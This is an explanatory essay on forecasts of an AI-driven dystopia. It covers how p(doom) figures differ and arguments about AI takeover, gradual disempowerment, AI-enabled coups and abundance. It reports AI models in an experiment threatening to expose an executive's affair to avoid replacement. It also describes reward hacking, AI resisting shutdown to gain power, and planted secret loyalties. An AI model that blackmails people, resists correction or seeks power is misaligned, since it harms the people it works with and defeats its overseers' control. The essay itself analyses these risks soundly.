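# Will AI lead to a dystopian future? Forecasts, the reasons they diverge, and what they mean for decisions such as having children

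## What counts as a dystopian future and how its likelihood is stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies building the most capable systems are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Some researchers and executives expect this to bring great wealth and end many diseases. Others expect human extinction, a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, or a world in which people survive but no longer influence how it runs. What people expect of the coming decades affects private decisions such as whether to have children, how much to save and what to study.

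The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. To use such a number, a reader has to know which outcome it refers to and what a probability can mean for something that happens once or never.

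### Five long-run outcomes

The possible futures fall roughly into five groups:

- Flourishing: most people live well, in freedom, and have a say in what happens next.
- A mixed world: AI brings large gains and serious losses, and life stays about as uneven as it is now.
- A reversible dystopia: most people live badly or without freedom for a long time, but some way out remains.
- A locked-in dystopia: the same conditions, with no realistic way out.
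- Extinction: no people are left.

Dystopia here means a lasting state of the world in which people survive but most of them live badly, without freedom, or without any say in their future. A recession or a short war does not qualify. Lock-in means that a regime, a set of values or some other condition has become nearly impossible to change. A world dictatorship that collapses after sixty years is a reversible dystopia, but it would be locked in if it could detect and stop all opposition permanently.

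Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's collective ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. It may end in extinction. If people survive, it is still a dystopia under the definition above, even if they are healthy and well fed, because they have no say in what comes next. Some people would not call such a comfortable life bad, and part of the disagreement over AI is about this question of value.

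Philosophers use the broader term existential catastrophe for an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the kind of world that becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the "most graspable" of these, which may be why it dominates public discussion.

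*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches the technology it could have had; flawed realisation, in which it reaches that technology but the outcome is lastingly bad; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches a good position and then ruins it. A locked-in dystopia counts as flawed realisation if it has advanced AI, and as permanent stagnation if it freezes technology at a lower level.

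Both philosophers measure the loss against what humanity could have become, which may not match how well people actually live. If living standards stayed at today's level forever, that might be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though many people would be content. The sixty-year dictatorship would not qualify, although a child born in its first year could spend most of a lifetime under it.

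### One set of beliefs, four figures

An invented respondent, Nadia, gives flourishing a 35% chance, a mixed world 40%, a reversible dystopia 15%, a locked-in dystopia 5% and extinction 5%. She assigns 25 of the 40 points for mixed worlds to worlds that stay mediocre even though nothing would stop people in them from doing far better. Her probability of a dystopian future depends on which of these outcomes the question counts as dystopian.

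| Question about the future with AI | What Nadia adds up | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will humanity go extinct? | Extinction | 5% |
| Will there be an existential catastrophe? | Extinction and locked-in dystopia | 10% |
| Will the outcome be bad? | Extinction and both kinds of dystopia | 25% |
| Will the future fall far short of its potential? | Extinction, locked-in dystopia and the mediocre mixed worlds | 35% |

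Nadia leaves reversible dystopias out of her last answer because she expects the world to recover from them and do well. Her highest figure is seven times her lowest, although her views have not changed.

### What people mean by p(doom)

Most figures in the public debate are estimates of p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of stating such probabilities, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to careful reasoning, and spread after an open letter on AI in 2023.

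People differ on what "doom" includes. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes it to mean extinction, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the related term "x-risk" in the same narrow sense. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

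One person's estimate can be reported as the probability of different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, is known for an estimate of 10% to 20%. Axios gives it as the chance of extinction, and Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. But in an interview in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave the same range for AI systems "taking over", which is disempowerment and need not kill anyone. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes the two outcomes. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without better methods for making it do what they intend, but says only that most people "could die".

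A forecast's deadline can also change when someone restates it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes the post but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

The figures below come from several years of interviews and posts, and the third column matters as much as the second.

| Person | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | p(doom), no further definition | Cosmos Institute |
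| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | Extinction, or AI taking control | Axios, Fortune |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | About 20% | p(doom), no further definition | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | A global catastrophe | Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* |
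| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | About 95–100% | p(doom), no further definition | Cosmos Institute |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom), no further definition | Axios |

Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gives no probability but considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The table does not rank these people by pessimism. Amodei may well be more hopeful than Hubinger, because his 25% covers a much wider range of events than Hubinger's 10% and, unlike Hubinger's, has no ten-year limit.

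A single number also does not show what the speaker assumes other people will do. Two people might both say 60%, one because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it can but will not bother. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore favours giving a separate probability for each response society might choose. These are conditional forecasts, meaning that each assumes something else happens first.

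For someone planning a life, the worst fault of p(doom) is that it usually combines extinction and dystopia in one number. Two friends might both say 10%, one meaning sudden extinction and the other a permanent police state. The first fears that a child's life would be cut short, while the second fears that it would be long and unfree, and perhaps not worth living. Retirement savings would be useless after extinction, but they might matter a great deal under a police state if it did not seize them.

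### Probabilities for events that happen once

A probability for a one-off event such as extinction is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the next century many times and count how often the event happens. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability considers it about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of ten.

A probability estimate does not show how much the person giving it knows. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares a fair coin with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. A person should put the probability of heads at 50% for both, despite knowing far more about the fair coin. Similarly, an estimate of 10% for AI catastrophe may come from years of work or a moment's thought.

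Forecasters can still show that their degrees of belief deserve attention by being well calibrated, which means that about 20% of the events to which they give a 20% chance happen. A single question is almost no evidence of calibration, since an event with a 20% chance may or may not occur, but several hundred questions can reveal that a forecaster is habitually too confident or too timid. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasters in tournaments, and those with outstanding records, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year, became known as superforecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, when they say 23% instead of 20%, the difference is informative.

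None of this is easy to apply to forecasts for the year 2100. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) summarises Tetlock's method as defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, and observes that waiting is a poor plan when the event is everyone's death. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after extinction, and although people could score them after a dystopia, the results would come too late for anyone deciding today whether to have children.

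Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if humanity survives, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1.

The Cosmos Institute essay also objects that good forecasting records on elections and ceasefires come from questions with many precedents and quick feedback, and AI catastrophe has neither. Forecasters must first decide whether to treat it as a new technology going wrong, the extinction of a species, or the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, and each choice suggests a different starting probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alexander replies that people are not wholly ignorant. They know that most technologies have not destroyed the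 world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He thinks they can weigh such facts to reach a probability, which they should treat as tentative.

The objection seems right about how much trust these numbers deserve, but it does not show that they are all equally good. People can still examine the reasons behind each one and test forecasts of smaller events along the way. Tetlock is now involved in a project that collects forecasts of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford thinks the smaller losses, which people can observe, may reveal something about the larger risks. This is only a partial check, because a forecaster who judges industrial accidents well might still misjudge the risk of a takeover.

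### Guesses, and acting on them

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's own figure as "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he meant the figure to point to a serious risk, not to make a specific prediction, and that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

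Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that the public assumes an AI researcher who states a probability has followed an established procedure rather than guessed, because people mostly encounter probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where experts do follow one.

People who ignore the numbers still make decisions that imply a probability. Suppose that insurance against a loss of £10,000 costs £100. Someone who considers only average gains and losses, and turns the policy down, is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. People who save for a pension are likewise assuming it is likely enough that they will live to draw it and that the money will still be worth having.

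The Cosmos Institute essay fairly replies that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and change course as evidence comes in. In the insurance example, too, the refusal implies only that the chance is below 1%. So a person making a decision needs a rough range, and needs to know whether the choice would change within it. Someone who would have a child whether the risk was 2% or 20% can make that decision without knowing which figure is correct.

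Hinton's bus analogy is a poor fit for the decision to have a child. A government can stop AI development, but a couple already faces the risk, like everyone else, and can choose only how to live with it.

### Median and mean

Surveys and forecasting panels combine many people's answers, and the figure they report can depend on how they combine them. Suppose five people put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median (the middle answer) is 5%, while the mean (the average) is 20%. If the most worried person's answer drops from 80% to 30%, the mean falls to 10% but the median stays at 5%.

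Estimates of AI risk often look like this, with most answers low and a few very high, so the mean is usually well above the median. The median is the middle answer, and it stays the same however high the most worried members' estimates are. The mean is the right figure for a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the correct probability, but a single extreme answer can change it a lot. A report that "experts put the risk at 20%" could describe a group in which four out of five people said 12% or less.

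## Arguments that advanced AI will lead to a lasting bad future

People who expect AI to lead to a lasting bad future have different paths in mind. AI systems might take power for themselves. Governments and companies might stop needing people and so stop serving them. A small group might use AI to seize control and keep it, or a comfortable society might settle for a small part of what it could have had. Only the first requires AI to act against its makers' wishes, so even if engineers prevented it completely, the other three could still happen.

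### AI systems that take power for themselves

This argument usually starts from instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI system is trying to do, it will probably do it better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what people intended, might therefore seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

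*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turns this idea into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help those plans | 65% | 65% |
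| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

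The result is a probability of about 5% that humans will be permanently disempowered, with or without extinction. A system might gain control with weapons, but Carlsmith thinks it could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling services that people want.

Modest changes in the premises' probabilities change the result a great deal. Giving each of the six premises a probability of 80% yields 26%, while giving each 90% yields 53%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures produced results from about 1% to about 40%.

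By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%. The first two premises are easier to believe now that several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and treating both as certain would raise his original figure to about 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate is broader than the original, which stopped at 2070 and left out disasters caused by people misusing AI. He also wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the best plan available is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time.

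### The dispute over multiplying six probabilities

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, put the risk at 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%.

Part of his complaint is that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then produces an answer of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%.

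Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages, with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the remaining stages should rise. Forecasters find it hard to allow for this when they are only imagining the early successes.

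Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts that people can misuse the method but thinks it generally helps. Businesses often predict sales by estimating what share of customers will continue from each step to the next, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. Carlsmith defends the method because some predictions come true only if several things happen. For example, someone estimating the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, should multiply the probabilities of those events.

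Soares shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), its chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without one of these conditions, whereas nearly every AI takeover scenario includes most of his six premises.

Carlsmith seems right about that, but Soares has a point about how the premises are connected. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, companies must have used it recklessly and governments must have failed to stop them, which makes a complete loss of control more likely too. Carlsmith said he was considering changing that premise for this reason. Raising its probability from 40% to 70% would bring his total to 9%, still far below 77%. When Soares tried the six-premise version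 himself, his estimate fell only to 69%. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from what they believe about AI, especially how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power.

### How much power an AI system would want

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this route have proved much less than they need to. Power may be useful for an agent's goals, but the agent may have other goals that stop it from pursuing power. For example, Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Wanting some power is also very different from wanting permanent control over humanity.

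Misalignment does not close the gap either, because it comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have found many cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, but the examples Thorstad discusses are minor. One system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, so it learned to turn the red block on its side. More capable systems may also understand instructions better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

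A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act, though. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which 16 models from several companies handled email for fictional firms. In one scenario the model discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many models threatened to reveal the affair. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. The experiment is good evidence that a model can understand a moral rule and still break it. It does little to support the step Thorstad finds missing, that AI systems would try to rule the world.

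Thorstad may be asking for too much when he wants proof that a wide range of AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that some would. A single such system would be enough if it were far more capable than everything that might contain it. If such systems were rare and no more capable than the rest, well-behaved AI could help people stop them.

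### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than Carlsmith. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will want.
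2. Its goals will therefore differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can foresee. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans went on to invent contraception.
3. Few of the goals a superintelligence might end up with would be best served by keeping people alive. It would not have to hate anyone to use the Earth's resources for something else.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity.
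5. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a system this powerful would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should stop developing such systems. On their account this route ends in extinction.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review that year, found the comparison with evolution weak. He also thought the book assumed a sudden jump in AI ability and treated every misalignment as catastrophic, a complaint similar to Thorstad's. Carlsmith had already answered the evolution comparison in the exchange with Soares, arguing that AI developers can watch for unwanted goals and change the training to remove them, which evolution did not do. How well developers can do this is uncertain, especially if a system has learned to hide its goals.

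The sudden jump matters most, because it determines whether the world gets a warning. Soares believes that a small improvement in the quality of thinking can produce a large change in what it achieves. For example, he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. AI might therefore go very quickly from being unable to do serious damage to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the example fairly convincing, but pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and that it took years before aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic. He expects smaller disasters to come first. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and he thinks an AI disaster that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.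 Soares is not reassured, because Covid-19 was, in his words, a "10 trillion dollar warning shot", and he did not expect it to end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Events so far lend some support to each side. AI systems have misbehaved in small and visible ways, as Carlsmith expected, and researchers have been able to study the failures. But Yudkowsky and Soares are describing systems much more capable than today's, so these failures do not refute them. Companies have also kept working towards superintelligence while their own employees warn of extinction, which is roughly how Soares said people would respond to warnings.

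People could reverse a takeover only in its early stages. Carlsmith considers a case in which people cannot remove a misaligned system and must share power with it, but he doubts the arrangement would last, because the system would still have reasons to seek more power.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which no AI system has to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions need people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs some public cooperation. Companies need staff and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

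Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost all work. Companies that keep humans in charge then lose business to companies that don't. As wages shrink relative to the economy, workers account for a smaller share of spending, so businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The decline may begin before AI can do the work, because people and firms will hesitate to invest in skills they expect to lose value.

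People would notice some of this and might vote to protect their position. But companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their new wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. A country or firm that held back might also fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues do not think the problem goes away if each AI system faithfully does what its owner wants.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. If that loss of influence lasts, this is a dystopia despite the comfort. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, people might still have cheap entertainment but struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit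 and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

The doubtful step is the claim that states will serve people less if they need them less. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Norway earns a lot from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it has remained democratic. These examples show that people can keep political power without being the main source of a state's income. But no state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people, so neither example is very close to the scenario. Pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger workers, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country.

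*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If voters slowed the technology once it began to hurt them, the process might stop halfway. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect institutions to set the pace in any case.

Evidence from the labour market is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. One would expect the Stanford result early in the process, but also if AI were only changing which jobs young people take. Neither study measured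 political influence, which matters most to this argument.

People could reverse gradual disempowerment fairly easily at first, while they still have votes, property and jobs that others depend on. It would get harder as they lost these, and there might be no obvious moment to act. Past regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on the people they were failing. A state run by AI might not depend on its people, so it might survive even if it failed them.

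### A small group that seizes power and keeps it

The need for other people's cooperation also protects against coups. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them may refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. Its main concern is coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

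They see three main dangers. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks.

Rivals are the most obvious obstacle to a coup. Several companies, in more than one country, build advanced AI, and a group with no clear lead over the others would find it hard to overpower them. Competition protects better against a coup by a company than against one by a president, who already commands an army and would only have to make it obey unconditionally. For that case, Davidson and colleagues propose that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from several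 independent suppliers. They also want developers to check AI systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones. These measures don't require a scientific breakthrough, so the danger is more manageable than misaligned superintelligence, provided that people in power agree to limits on themselves. An elected government could also gradually weaken the checks on its power, a form of democratic backsliding that some forecasters try to predict.

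A coup would lead to a permanent dystopia only if the resulting regime lasted. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined what would allow a totalitarian regime to do so. Some of the harshest regimes of the twentieth century fell because they lost wars, and others softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. Popular revolt was not usually the cause. The example of richer and freer countries also weakened the leaders' belief in their own system. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state could last if it solved the problem of succession and had no free countries left to compete with, which would probably require a world government. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

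Caplan wrote before modern AI, which could make both conditions easier to meet. Software could keep enforcing a founder's orders after the founder's death, and it could read everyone's messages, so the regime wouldn't need millions of informers who might change sides. A regime with a decisive lead in AI might also conquer its rivals or keep them permanently weak. The second condition still seems harder to meet, because even an efficient dictatorship in one country would have to survive centuries of competition from abroad. It could also split at the top if several people controlled parts of the system.

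In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Apparently, one insider could alter what a widely used AI told the public. But the change was so crude that users spotted it almost at once, so the incident is not evidence that anyone could hide in an AI a loyalty designed to stay dormant until a coup.

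This route leads to dystopia, and extinction is unlikely because the rulers would want to survive. A national dictatorship would probably be reversible, but a global one with reliable AI enforcement might not be. A ruler who handed the army over to AI would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take power from everyone, including the ruler.

### A comfortable world that falls far short

In the last scenario, humanity survives and stays free but misses most of what it could have achieved. MacAskill (2025) argues in the essay series *Better Futures* that this is a serious risk and that people who care about the long-term future give it too little attention. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays, calls a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90%. The essay argues that only a narrow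 range of futures would be even mostly-great.

Part of the case is historical. Slave-owning societies did not generally regard themselves as moral disasters, and many people today think little about the treatment of animals on factory farms. A rich future society might make a mistake just as large, for example by creating conscious AI systems and exploiting them. The essay also treats the value of the future as a product of several factors, so one serious failure greatly reduces the total. Smaller shortfalls also compound. If a society gets 80% of the way to the ideal on each of five factors, such as how it treats digital minds and how it uses resources in space, it achieves only 33% of the possible value, which is below the mostly-great mark.

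The multiplication is open to the objection Soares raised against Carlsmith, that success on the different factors may be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about animals, for example, will probably think carefully about digital minds. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, similarly allows that society might reach a narrow target if most people came to accept the right moral view and acted on it, or if those who held it could strike a good compromise with everyone else. The model is also too optimistic in one respect. It multiplies positive numbers, so it cannot represent a world that contains more suffering than good.

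How bad a future is also depends on what a person values. If every additional happy life makes the world better, without limit, a civilisation that stays on one planet when it could have filled a galaxy has lost nearly all the value it could have had. Someone who cares mainly about whether the people who exist live well and freely would consider the loss small. MacAskill's best reply is that nobody knows which view is correct, so it would be rash to ignore the possibility of a huge loss. That is a reasonable argument for keeping options open, but it doesn't show that a comfortable world would be dystopian, and a child born into one might have an excellent life.

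Such a world would be reversible as long as people could change their minds and act on the change. It would become permanent if they fixed their values or divided up the resources of space too early, perhaps by building AI systems that enforced the first agreement forever. Very little that happened in 2025 or 2026 can confirm or refute predictions on this scale, but there are already small examples of this kind of decision. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and values of its model, Claude. A handful of employees are choosing values for a system that many people consult, although for now the company can still revise the document.

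## Arguments that the long-run outcome will be good or manageable

Most people who expect a good future accept that AI could do great harm, but they have different reasons for thinking it probably won't. Some expect enormous gains in health and wealth. Others think change will come slowly enough for institutions to adapt, or that early accidents will lead to rules in time to prevent worse harm. Still others distrust all predictions of doom because so many have failed. Each argument has to be tested against both extinction and dystopia, since it may be a reason to think only extinction is less likely.

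### Abundance

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the best-known hopeful account, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. It describes the first five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums up such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

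Amodei's argument depends on how much extra intelligence speeds up a given task. Sometimes it hardly helps, because cells grow at their own pace, particle physicists may lack data that only a bigger accelerator could supply, and laws and habits slow down anything that involves people. Biology has such obstacles too, but he thinks a few major discoveries get around them. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. For example, biologists found the DNA sequences behind CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use this part of the bacterial immune system to edit genes. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that they lacked insight rather than experiments.

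If hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made, and most don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that AI would speed up discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. He expects drug trials to be less of an obstacle than they are now. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups of patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

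Amodei expects AI to end nearly all infectious disease, possibly cut cancer deaths by 95%, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident about poor countries. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 per person would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full decade, or longer if the population grows.

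The premise looks stronger than it did in 2024, because AI systems now prove major unsolved theorems, one of the abilities in Amodei's definition. There has been little time to see whether that ability leads to cures, and the tenfold speed-up is still a guess.

Even if the guess is right, it does not make a good outcome likely, because the essay describes a world in which everything goes well. Amodei expects AI to advance health but sees "no strong reason" to think it will do the same for democracy or peace, since better propaganda and surveillance would help dictators. He hopes democracies will get ahead in AI and use their lead to spread freedom, but governments would have to choose that plan and carry it out.

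In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worries about AI systems that act against people, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, and governments or companies that use it to seize power. He also expects serious disruption to jobs and unforeseeable side effects from very fast change. He calls the odds of overcoming all this good. Elsewhere he estimates a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which gives some idea of what he means by good odds.

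Some of these dangers come from the abundance. An economy growing by 10% to 20% a year might have little use for most workers, and Amodei, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks democracy depends partly on the population being economically necessary. Advances in biology could also make it easier to kill people. Those with the skill to release a plague now usually have a career and a stable life to lose, but AI could give that skill to a disturbed loner who wants to kill. In the worst case Amodei considers, someone creates bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Other organisms might be unable to digest them, and they could crowd out all life on Earth, although scientists are very unsure about this.

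He also imagines people whose AI tells them what to do and say at every moment. Their lives would go well, but they would have no freedom. In November 2026 Axios described a debate over whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems, and said some people at Anthropic thought this might happen. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected any surrender of "human free will" and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. A society could agree with him and still gradually leave more decisions to machines because they decide faster.

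Abundance would prevent the kind of dystopia in which most people live badly because the world is too poor for anything better, but it would not rule out extinction or other kinds of dystopia.

Amodei sells AI, so he gains if people believe it will cure cancer. He may also gain from warnings, which make his product sound powerful. Quartz called the 2026 essay a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital." These incentives are a reason to check his claims, but they do not refute them or make the history of CRISPR less relevant.

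### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that decides its own future.

They distinguish several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as coding assistants. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and gradually reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital might buy software that reads scans better than its doctors, and still need years to change its staffing, insurance and records. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds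 that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge during this process, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, to drastic restrictions, which they think would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They give no probabilities and do not try to predict what happens after the coming decades.

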